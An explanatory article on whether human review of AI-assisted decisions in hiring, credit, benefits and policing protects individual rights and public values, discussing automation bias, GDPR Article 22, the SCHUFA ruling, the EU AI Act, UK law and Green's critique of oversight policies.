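# Whether human oversight secures public values in AI-assisted institutions

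## What human oversight is and what it is meant to protect

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having people monitor an AI system's output, with the power to correct, reject or stop it. Companies, hospitals, news organisations and government agencies use AI to grade applicants, draft articles, flag suspicious claims and recommend treatments. Many of them keep a person in charge of the final decision, and lawmakers in several places require it, on the theory that the person will catch the AI's errors. How well this works depends on the people and the software, and also on the employer, because the person checking the AI usually works for the organisation that chose to use it.

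Hiring offers a simple case. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describe a screen that they put in front of recruiters in 2023. It showed two job applicants, an AI grade for each, and a button to hire one or the other. One example looked like this, with marks running from ++ (strongly in favour) to −− (strongly against):

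| | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Male (++) | Female (−−) |
| Age | 18–34 (+) | 35–54 (=) |
| Nationality | German (+) | Italian (−) |
| Education | Middle (=) | Low (=) |
| Income | High (++) | High (++) |
| Interview | Low (−) | Low (−) |
| Overall grade | + | − |

Applicant A gets the better grade. The two applicants score the same on education, income and interview, so the whole difference comes from gender, nationality and age, with gender counting most. A recruiter who picks A for the better grade has in effect preferred a younger German man to an older Italian woman because of those traits, even if the recruiter never considered them.

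Suppose a real company used such a screen. The recruiter would be the reviewer, the person who checks AI output on an institution's behalf, and the company, which uses the system and employs the recruiter, would be the institution. In other settings the reviewer may be an editor, a doctor or a caseworker. A system has a human in the loop if a person must approve or decide each case before the AI's output takes effect, as happens here because the company hires nobody until the recruiter clicks. Choosing B would be an override, a decision to depart from what the AI recommended. A recruiter who clicked the higher grade every time without reading the rows would be doing a token review, which exists on paper but involves no independent judgement. If B complained and the company blamed the recruiter, who had no say in choosing or designing the system, the recruiter would be in what the researcher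 Madeleine Clare Elish named a moral crumple zone. A person in that position takes the blame for a system's failure while having little control over it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

### When people can step in

The recruiter acts before the decision takes effect. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the EU institutions' data protection authority, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), treats this stage as the most consequential because a person can still step in before anyone is harmed.

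Oversight can also mean monitoring a running system. People watch its output and intervene when something looks wrong, but most cases go through without anyone reading them. A safety driver in a self-driving car does this, and so does an analyst who checks a tenth of last month's hiring decisions to see whether women fared worse. The analyst may spot a pattern that comparing any two applicants would not reveal. But the EDPS points out that by the time decisions are sampled they have already taken effect, and that errors in the files outside the sample may never come to light.

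In review on appeal, someone looks at a decision again because the person it hurt, here applicant B, asked the company to do so. This puts the burden on B. She has to know that a machine graded her, which people often don't, and suspect that something went wrong, even though she sees only her own rejection and not A's marks.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how these jobs fall to different people in a hospital. A radiologist corrects an error in an AI-generated report on one patient. A system designer watches for a gradual decline in the tool's accuracy and eventually retrains it. A compliance officer reads patient reports and can order the retraining.

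Institutional oversight is control over whether and how an organisation may use an AI system at all, including whether the hospital should have the tool. In the hiring case, this would have come much earlier, when someone at the company asked whether software should grade applicants and whether gender should be one of its inputs. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reserves "human oversight" for judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a specific output, as when a judge decides whether to follow a risk score that recommends releasing a defendant before trial. Gaube and colleagues use the term far more broadly and would count the compliance officer. This difference can make two writers seem to disagree when they don't. Evidence that recruiters miss bad grades counts against review of single outputs, but it has little bearing on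 whether an analyst with a year of data would miss them too.

It also affects who can fix which problems. According to the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm has a faulty design, and institutions should not deploy it until they have dealt with the risks. A recruiter who overrides half the grades can't act on that advice unless the company has given her what the checklist calls "stop-the-line" authority, the power to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal.

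### Individual rights and public values

People have hoped that oversight would improve accuracy, safety and trust, among other things. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) judge that its most important aim has lately become reducing risks to fundamental rights. These are legally protected claims of individuals, such as non-discrimination, privacy, due process and free expression. Applicant B has such a claim, so she can say what the wrong was and, at least in principle, take it to a court or a regulator.

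Public values are what an institution owes the public beyond individual rights, such as accurate news, fair access to care and accountable government. The EDPS draws a similar distinction when it warns that automated decisions can violate individual rights and also do "broader harm to democratic processes and societal cohesion".

The two often go together, but one can exist without the other. A local newspaper might let an AI system choose its front-page stories, and the system might favor crime and football over the hospital board because they draw more clicks. Even if every story were true and the paper defamed nobody, invaded nobody's privacy and discriminated against nobody, it would fail the town if residents learned only after the vote that their maternity ward was closing. Conversely, a benefits agency might use AI to recover a great deal of stolen money, which the public has good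 reason to want, but cut off one innocent family without a hearing.

Human review works differently for individual rights than for public values. Someone whose rights are violated may complain, so an appeal can at least begin, but readers who never saw a story don't know what to complain about. Checking outputs one at a time is also a poor way to protect public values, because an editor may find every front page defensible while the loss shows only over months. Discrimination may also become evident only across many decisions, such as a thousand rejections of women, but the threat of a lawsuit gives the company a reason to count them. With public values, the institution usually decides for itself whether to measure its performance and what counts as good performance.

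### What it takes to correct an error

For review to correct a wrong output, four things must all happen:

1. The reviewer looks at the case.
2. The reviewer notices the error.
3. The reviewer has the authority to override.
4. The reviewer uses that authority.

Human oversight can fail because the overseer is not paying attention. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor, US investigators faulted both the driver's distraction and Uber's system design, which did not do enough to keep her attention on the road.

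Noticing takes knowledge as well as attention. The recruiter has to see that A and B differ in gender, nationality and age but not in income or interview, and nobody could see this on a screen that showed only the overall grades.

An institution may invite outsiders to scrutinise a system without giving them authority over it. When Ofqual, the British exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, it set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

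A reviewer may also have the authority to override a system but not use it. The EDPS notes that people hesitate to override because they fear the consequences for themselves if the system turns out to have been right. For example, a recruiter who hires B over the higher-graded A will have to justify that choice if B performs badly, but can blame the grade if they hire A and A performs badly.

Sterz and colleagues reach a similar list by asking what a person needs to reduce a risk. Their conditions are causal power (the ability to change the outcome), epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control (which includes keeping one's attention on a dull task) and fitting intentions (wanting to reduce the risk). These overlap a good deal with the four links, although they describe the person rather than events. A lack of fitting intentions can break the last link even when nothing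 else is wrong. A reviewer who looks, notices a problem and has full authority may still not act on it because they care more about filling the vacancy by Friday.

The chance that a reviewer corrects a wrong output is the product of the chances that each link holds, given that the ones before it have held. If each of the four chances were 90%, the reviewer would correct about 66% of wrong outputs (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). These numbers are made up, but because the chances multiply, repairing one link may achieve little. If reviewers notice only one error in five, at least four in five will still go through, even if the reviewers have full authority to correct them.

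Evidence about one link therefore doesn't settle whether the others hold. An experiment in which people fail to spot faulty advice can help show whether overseers notice problems. Records of how long an insurer's doctors spend on each claim can help show whether they look. If recruiters tell an interviewer that they would never go against company policy, that can help show whether they use their authority, but not whether they would have seen the problem.

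### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. It includes discounting information that contradicts the output (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes errors of omission, where people fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, from errors of commission, where they act on its wrong advice.

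Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when following it would give better results. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people became less willing to rely on a statistical model after seeing it make forecasting errors, even if they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. Kahn and colleagues give an example from 1988, when the crew of the American warship Vincennes rejected a computer system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner and shot the plane down.

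The four-link chain covers only wrong outputs. Reviewers can also overturn correct ones, so any estimate of what review achieves has to subtract the errors they add from the errors they fix. *Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, uses the example of DocBot, an imaginary hospital tool that misdiagnoses 10 patients in 100. If a doctor corrects 66% of those errors but also overturns 5% of the correct diagnoses, about 3.4 of the original errors remain and the doctor adds 4.5 new ones. Roughly 8 patients in 100 are then misdiagnosed, a modest improvement. If the doctor overturns 8% of the correct diagnoses instead, the total rises to between 10 and 11, slightly worse than the tool on its own.

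This is also why we can learn so little from counting overrides. A recruiter who accepts 95 grades in 100 may be paying little attention, or the grades may be good, and to tell which, someone has to know which grades were wrong. Kahn and colleagues avoided this problem by having people identify aircraft from pictures. Because the correct answers were known, they could count how often people followed wrong advice and how often they rejected correct advice. Employers can rarely do this, because a company that hires one candidate never finds out how another would have done.

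### Three views of the reviewer's worth

People who accept these definitions still disagree about what the reviewer contributes. One view is that human review protects people, because a person can catch errors and consider circumstances that a machine misses. Green argues that it gives false security, because reviewers can't reliably do the job that policies assign to them, and their presence makes flawed systems look acceptable. A third view is that the institution's aims matter more than whether a human is present, so a reviewer whose employer wants speed or savings will mostly deliver those.

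## The case for human review, and the laws built on it

Suppose a factory's clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late five times in a month and recommends a formal warning. A manager who talks to her may learn that the bus company has cancelled the early service, or that she has been taking her father to dialysis. The case for human review rests largely on the manager's ability to consider facts that the software does not record, explain his decision to her, and answer for it if she appeals.

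### Treating people as individuals

Aristotle told judges to treat like cases alike, but he also held that human behaviour is one of the things about which nobody can "pronounce rightly in general terms". Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, connects the second point with what the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer calls particularised justice and German lawyers call *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, justice in the particular case. On this view, people have a claim to be assessed on their own qualities and circumstances, so an official who decides someone's case from what similar people did in the past treats that person unfairly, even if the prediction is accurate.

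A predictive model can't meet this standard because it predicts from similar past cases, so everyone with the same recorded features gets the same output. More data about each person makes these groups smaller, but a model that uses an applicant's exam score, school and first language still gives the same output to everyone who shares all three. Binns therefore thinks that even the models that computer scientists call "individually fair", because they give similar people similar results, don't really treat anyone as an individual. That would take a decision-maker who is willing to consider new kinds of information and reasoning as they come up.

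Designers can sometimes add a missing consideration to the software. Binns imagines two college applicants with the same exam score, one of whom took the exam in a second language, and a college that adjusts its measure to count that applicant as better qualified. Many applicants take exams in a second language, so a designer is likely to think of this. A designer is much less likely to plan for an applicant whose exam room flooded halfway through. If this is right, a reviewer adds most when the important fact is rare or unforeseen, and much less when it is common enough to go into the software.

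Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, considers judges' growing use of predictive scores incompatible with law's commitment to individualised justice, because law has traditionally tried to understand the particular person through careful evaluation, whereas a score draws its authority from patterns in a population.

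Even with complete information, someone may still have to decide what a policy requires. Green rejects most human oversight policies but explains well why people want this discretion. Judges, police officers, teachers and social workers are what the political scientist Michael Lipsky calls street-level bureaucrats, who apply general policies to particular people. They must treat everyone equally by following rules but also respond to each person's situation, and doing more of one means doing less of the other. Their goals are also often vague or in conflict. A social worker may be told both to keep families together and to protect children from neglect. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a Pennsylvania county uses for reports of possible neglect, estimates how likely it is that a child will be removed from home within two years. Even a perfectly accurate estimate wouldn't determine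 how the social worker should weigh the two aims.

A person can also give reasons, and whoever hears them can reply. If the factory manager says that the employee never called in, she can show him the call on her phone. He also knows that he may have to defend the warning to his own boss or to a tribunal, which gives him some reason to be careful, whereas nobody can discipline or embarrass a model. This argument only works if the manager actually controls the outcome, since otherwise he is just a convenient person to blame. Green also cites research in which people considered algorithms' decisions less trustworthy and less fair than humans' decisions, and found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them. Courts and welfare offices need people to accept their decisions, so they have reason to care about this even where the algorithm is more accurate.

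This argument depends on reviewers being able to correct a tool's mistakes, and there is some evidence that they can. Green cites an evaluation of the Allegheny tool in which staff overrode many of its errors.

Binns discusses two drawbacks of the argument. First, individual justice has to coexist with consistency and non-discrimination. A manager who forgives lateness for dialysis but not for a child's asthma may be judging each case on its merits, or he may just like one employee better. Second, institutions may apply human judgement unevenly. If the manager hears only from employees confident enough to speak up, shy ones get only the clocking-in system's recommendation. Green adds that algorithms have made some policy-relevant predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants. So the case for human review is strongest for decisions that depend on ethical judgement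 or unusual context, where Green accepts that individual justice requires human judgement. It is much weaker for tasks such as checking whether an application arrived before the deadline.

### Article 22 and the word "solely"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The law's preamble gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention.

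Although the article is worded as a right, the EU's Court of Justice treats it as a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody complains. A company may fully automate a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. The person must then at least be able to get a human to intervene, express their point of view and contest the decision. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data such as health and ethnicity.

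Human review can therefore happen at two points. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), distinguishes them in *What are the ADM safeguards?* (ADM is automated decision-making). "Human involvement" happens while an institution is making the decision, and if it is meaningful, the rules on solely automated decisions don't apply. "Human intervention" is a safeguard that people can request after a solely automated decision.

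In the hiring screen with applicants A and B, Article 22 would cover B if the software had rejected her without anyone looking. The company would need one of the exceptions, and she could ask for a person to reconsider and tell that person her side. If a recruiter reads both rows and picks A, Article 22 doesn't apply, so B has no right under it to be heard. She still has the protection of discrimination law and her general right to see her data.

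This result is strange given the philosophical argument. A reviewer can treat B as an individual only by learning information about her that the software lacks, and the obvious way to learn it is to ask her. Yet the law guarantees her a chance to speak when the decision is automated but not when a recruiter makes it. That makes sense only if human decision-makers listen without being legally required to.

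The article also covers only decisions about a person. A newspaper that lets software choose its front page makes no such decision about any reader, even if the town is less informed as a result. Similarly, the ICO says in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) that a video service's automated recommendations typically don't affect viewers significantly enough to count. Article 22 protects individual rights, and it protects public values only when the public is harmed through a decision about a particular person.

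### When a score is itself the decision

Companies might try to avoid Article 22 by having one firm's software produce a score and another firm's employee sign the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with such an arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case.

SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay loans and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a loan to a woman whom the judgment calls OQ, she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but said the factors and their weights were a trade secret. It added that the lenders made the actual decisions.

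If SCHUFA had been right about that, OQ could have learned very little from anyone. SCHUFA would not have had to explain the logic behind her score, because only the lender had made a decision. The lender couldn't have explained it either, because lenders generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates scores.

The court worked through the three conditions in Article 22. It held that the word "decision" is broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated the score automatically. On the third condition, the effect on OQ, the referring German court had found that banks refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases" if the score is too low. The CJEU concluded that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It said a narrower reading would create a risk of circumvention.

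SCHUFA therefore needed one of the three exceptions, and it owed people like OQ meaningful information about the logic involved. The German court doubted that national law supplied an exception, because the relevant statute regulated how companies use scores, not how they produce them.

This test is useful because it depends on how much the score influences the outcome, not on how hard the loan officer thought, so a court doesn't have to decide whether a bank that follows nearly every score has lazy staff or very good scores. If low scores almost always lead to refusals, the agency can't avoid Article 22 by arguing that a loan officer signed the decision.

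But the ruling has limits. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. "Almost all cases" is an easy standard to apply when refusal is nearly automatic, but the judgment gives no number, and it's unclear how it would apply to lenders who follow the score 70% of the time. The court's argument about circumvention also concerned a scorer, a lender and a customer, whereas an employer that builds its own grading software knows both the grade and the method, so it can't claim, as a bank could, that it has no explanation to give. The court's broad definition of a decision might still cover the employer's grades. The ruling puts duties on whoever produces the score, but it doesn't make the loan officer any better at reviewing.

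### The AI Act's rules for makers and users

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires human oversight of every system classed as high-risk, whereas under the GDPR a human decision-maker takes a case out of Article 22. The high-risk uses include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, so the hiring screen would probably count.

Article 14 applies to the provider, the company that develops the system. It must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. In particular, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

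- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it, with a button or something similar.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that use faces or other biometric data to identify people at a distance. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration and border control where they consider it disproportionate.

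The line on automation bias is unusual, since few laws name a psychological tendency and require engineers to design for it. But it demands little, because it concerns only whether reviewers are aware that they may trust the machine too much, and a warning on the screen might be enough for that. A recruiter who knows that people rely too heavily on grades can still rely too heavily on a particular grade.

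Article 26 requires the deployer, the institution that uses the system, to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". This is the closest either article comes to addressing the reviewer's working conditions. A regulator could argue that a recruiter with ten seconds per applicant lacks the necessary support. But the article sets no minimum time or maximum caseload, and it expressly leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources and activities in carrying out oversight. The employer still decides how many files the recruiter gets, who her boss is, and what counts as doing the job well.

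None of this binds anyone yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for systems built into products, but the EU postponed both dates with Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The leasing industry's European association, Leaseurope (2026), gives the new dates:

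| Type of high-risk system | Old start date | New start date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone, such as software for hiring or credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Built into a product | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

So for at least another year, there will be no enforcement record to show how regulators interpret "necessary support" or what they do about a reviewer who has formal authority but never uses it. The Act's separate rules on labelling AI-generated content exempt some text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility.

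### What other policies require

The EU is far from alone. Green collected 41 documents from around the world that set rules or give official guidance on human oversight of government algorithms, and sorted them by what they demand:

| Approach | Documents | What kind of documents |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | 20 laws or bills |
| Stress human discretion | 14 | 1 law, 3 guidance documents, 10 documents on US risk-assessment tools |
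| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | 2 laws or bills, 5 guidance documents |

Most of the documents on solely automated decisions resemble the GDPR. Argentina, Kenya, Mauritius and South Africa prohibit such decisions by default, while others, such as Brazil and Bahrain, allow them but require protections for the people affected. Twelve of the documents include a right to human intervention after the decision.

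The documents on discretion let officials use an algorithm as long as they remain free to disagree with it. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), for example, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges at sentencing to consider scores from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. The court acknowledged that COMPAS was imperfect and relied on judges to exercise discretion about each defendant. The ruling applies the individual justice argument, that a flawed score is acceptable because a person will consider the defendant as an individual. That argument depends heavily on whether judges actually do this.

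The documents that call for meaningful input don't define it precisely. Green finds three common elements. The reviewer must be able to disagree with the algorithm, must understand how it works, and must consider all the relevant information without depending on the algorithm's recommendation.

Of the 23 laws and bills in the survey, 20 restrict only decisions made without human involvement, which is the least demanding approach. The demand for meaningful review appeared mostly in guidance. However, the survey dates from 2022, and at least one country has since added the word "meaningful" to its main privacy statute.

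### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* rewrote Article 22 of it. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. The required safeguards took effect on 5 February 2026, according to *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026).

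Although Parliament made the definition stricter, it now generally allows fully automated decisions, except for some that use sensitive data or rely on one particular legal basis. In return, institutions must tell people about significant decisions of this kind and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026) quotes the ICO describing this as a change from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

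The Act doesn't define "meaningful". It lets a minister specify, with Parliament's approval, cases that do or don't qualify, so a government could tighten or loosen the test. The same Act sets a much weaker standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions fall outside the rules on entirely automated processing if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". This standard would apparently be met even if an officer never took that opportunity.

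For everyone else, the ICO has published draft guidance. It says that for involvement to be meaningful, a person should:

- review the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

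The reviewer should do this for every decision, because spot checks leave the unchecked decisions with no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement. The institution should record how the person was involved.

One of the ICO's examples resembles the factory case. An automated clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and a human resources manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO treats this as meaningful involvement, but the manager looks only at what the system collected. He may catch a mistake, such as a clock that ran ten minutes fast, but he won't hear about the cancelled bus. The ICO's criteria refer to the factors behind the decision, whereas Binns's argument depends on the reviewer learning something beyond those factors. A review can therefore satisfy the ICO's draft and still miss much of what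 makes human judgement valuable.

The guidance is also unfinished. The ICO opened a consultation on it on 31 March 2026 and still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report published on 13 November. A statutory code of practice will follow, and Arnold & Porter expects in *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) that courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases. That would give the word "meaningful" more legal force than guidance can.

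### Does a token reviewer satisfy the law?

Green argues that a rule against "solely" automated decisions, read literally, can be avoided with any nominal human involvement. Such a rule may therefore encourage institutions to employ someone to click "approve" and change nothing else.

How much an institution is tempted to appoint a token reviewer depends on what it gains. Under the GDPR, a company with no reviewer faces a prohibition with three exceptions, so it could gain a lot from a token one. Britain has arguably weakened the incentive to fake human review, because a company with no reviewer can usually go ahead as long as it offers the safeguards. A token reviewer would only spare it from offering them. Under the AI Act, an institution has much less to gain, because the duties on high-risk systems apply even with a human in the loop.

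On paper, the law meets the objection fairly well. Regulators rejected the literal reading of Article 22 years ago. Green quotes 2018 guidance from the EU's data protection regulators that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and 2020 guidance in which the ICO said the same about rubber-stamping. In a 2019 post, the ICO wrote that reviewers should not "routinely" apply the system's recommendation and need the "authority and competence" to go against it. So a company whose recruiter always clicks the higher grade can't safely claim to be outside Article 22. If an outside vendor supplies the grades, SCHUFA suggests that the vendor may be making the decisions itself.

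Meaningful review is hard to enforce because a token review can leave the same trace as a real one, a name next to an approval. The ICO wants institutions to keep records of how the reviewer was involved, but the institutions write those records themselves. A regulator could learn more by timing reviewers or by inserting files with known errors to see who catches them, but none of the ICO's five criteria requires either.

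In Britain, the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes the ICO's conclusion that employers need a wider range of safeguards in recruitment than they seem to have. These findings show that institutions and the regulator differ on what counts as meaningful human involvement, though it's unclear from them how many employers set out to evade the rules and how many misunderstood them.

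The most prominent enforcement case offers little guidance on token human review. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber about €825 million, and Uber has appealed. *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (Gore-Langton, 2026) describes the fine as the second-largest ever under European privacy law. The investigation covered 2018 to 2022 and began with complaints from 171 French drivers. According to *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (Xinhua, 2026), Uber's software could suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and drivers with persistently low ratings could lose their accounts permanently. The fine shows that ignoring Article 22 can be expensive. But *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that there was no human review at all, so the regulator didn't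 have to decide whether a reviewer was only a token.

A further problem is that, as Huq points out, the new British safeguards don't extend to decisions with meaningful human involvement, even where AI materially influences the outcome. Someone turned down by a careful but mistaken official therefore has fewer specific rights than someone turned down by a machine. Public authorities, unlike private employers, still have an older duty to take reasonable steps to inform themselves before they decide. This is the duty in Huq's title, named after a 1976 case about schools in Tameside.

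It helps to set the rules against the four things that must happen before a reviewer corrects an error:

| What must happen | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | ICO draft criteria |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer looks | Institution must assign people to oversight | Review of every decision, with spot checks not enough |
| The reviewer notices the error | Understanding of the system, awareness of automation bias, competence and training | Training, and attention to the relevant data |
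| The reviewer has authority | Ability to override or stop the system | Discretion and authority to change the decision |
| The reviewer uses it | "Necessary support", undefined | No specific criterion |

The rules cover reviewers' knowledge and authority in the most detail, and an institution can document both with training certificates and job descriptions. They give the least attention to whether reviewers who disagree with the system will act on their disagreement. The ICO's criteria don't cover what happens to a recruiter whose manager thinks she overrides too many grades, and Article 26 lets the company that bought the software decide how to organise her work.

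## The case that human review gives false security

Green expects laws such as Article 22 and the AI Act to disappoint even where institutions obey them in good faith. They take for granted that a person can supervise an algorithm, and lawmakers who appeal to human rights and dignity rarely cite evidence for this. His argument has four steps:

1. People can't reliably do what oversight policies ask of them, which is to catch an algorithm's errors, correct its biases and supply the individual judgement it lacks.
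2. Policies nevertheless treat a person's presence as the thing that makes a risky system acceptable.
3. Agencies therefore adopt faulty systems that they would otherwise have had to repair or reject.
4. When such a system does harm, the blame falls on the front-line worker who used it, while the officials who chose it and the vendors who built it escape.

He concludes that governments should stop relying on human oversight as the remedy for bad algorithms.

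One of his examples is the first known American arrest caused by faulty facial recognition. Detroit police arrested a Black man solely because of a plainly wrong match. The three companies behind the software blamed its users. The police chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" but the investigation, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet by the chief's own account the system was wrong 96% of the time, so the department was relying on its detectives to reject almost every match.

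A defender could reply that even a tool this poor can produce useful leads if police find independent evidence before they arrest anyone. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but argues that their superiors and the vendors made the more important decisions when they introduced software known to identify Black faces poorly into the US city with the largest share of Black residents.

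### Why each kind of policy falls short

Rules against "solely" automated decisions are the easiest to avoid, because an institution can add a token reviewer. Even when institutions follow them in good faith, these rules don't cover many of the government algorithms that cause the most public anger, because humans already make the final decisions, as judges do on bail and social workers do on which families to investigate. Green also doesn't expect much from a right to request human review afterwards, because the reviewer has to judge the algorithm's output, and people do this badly. Green seems to dismiss this right too quickly, because someone who appeals can supply facts that the algorithm never had.

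Clyde (2021) argues in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* that a social network with enough staff to judge every post properly wouldn't need the software. In practice, moderators see only the posts that the software flags, so they never see the harmful ones it misses. The argument about staffing depends on checking a decision taking about as long as making it. That isn't always true (an editor can usually check a story faster than a reporter can write it), but it is true where a careful check means starting again from the evidence.

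Green argues that policies that stress discretion fail because people who are free to disagree with an algorithm tend to do so when they should not. American judges have often overridden recommendations to release defendants and treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

He also finds a contradiction in *Loomis*, the Wisconsin case about risk scores at sentencing. The court praised the scores for helping judges reach better outcomes, but it upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge "would have imposed the same sentence regardless". Scores can't improve sentencing if judges may use them only when they would have passed the same sentence anyway. A judge could avoid the contradiction by treating the score like any other report in the file, which may change a sentence but never settles it. But a court can't justify using scores because they influence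 sentences and also treat their lack of influence as a safeguard.

Defenders of discretion can point to Allegheny County, where a technical fault made the county's screening tool miscalculate some of its inputs for a time, so hotline workers saw some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Many of the errors were mild, and the workers also had the call itself and the family's records. Still, this evidence comes from people doing their ordinary jobs, and it makes "people can't oversee algorithms" too strong as a general rule. Green, who cites the study, says only that people can't oversee algorithms reliably.

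He has another reply that doesn't depend on how well people perform. If an agency expects its staff to override a tool often, it evidently doesn't trust the tool and should improve it or stop using it. This is convincing when the tool is inaccurate, but less so when it is accurate on average and misses rare facts like the flooded exam room, since an agency could sensibly keep the tool and have a person handle the exceptions.

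The remaining option is "meaningful" review, but the policies Green surveyed gave no test for it. He also doubts that any of its three usual elements would help. Judges already have the authority to override algorithms, and often use it badly. Explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Automation bias persists despite training and explicit instructions to check the machine. The ICO's later draft criteria are more specific, but an institution could meet all of them without finding out whether its reviewers catch any errors.

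Lisanne Bainbridge described the difficulty behind these complaints in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". An agency buys an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to check its predictions. The best answer is that a reviewer only has to know something the algorithm doesn't, even if she predicts less well overall.

### The reviewer as reassurance

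Public registers of algorithms often mention that a human is involved. The entry for Avola, a Dutch benefits tool, describes it as decision support for caseworkers, who have the final say. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which this safeguard fails. Because a government database holds an out-of-date record, Avola recommends refusing benefits to someone who is entitled to them. The caseworker approves the refusal because she thinks Avola simply "implements the law" and so can't be affected by bad data. The register would give the public the same assurance even if caseworkers never caught such an error.

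Green reports that Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm for objectivity and precision, but when critics pointed out its limitations, the service called it a mere "second opinion" that staff had to review.

These examples support the claim that agencies use reviewers to defend their tools. They don't establish that the agencies would have given up the tools without a reviewer to point to, which is the least supported step in the argument. A police force short of leads might buy facial recognition even without one.

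Green thinks that even if detectives rejected every wrong match, police could still use facial recognition to expand surveillance, and critics would find the technology harder to argue against. But this is mainly an objection to surveillance. A defender of human review could accept it and still want reviewers for tools that don't expand surveillance.

### The moral crumple zone

The last step of the argument, about blame, draws on Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board.

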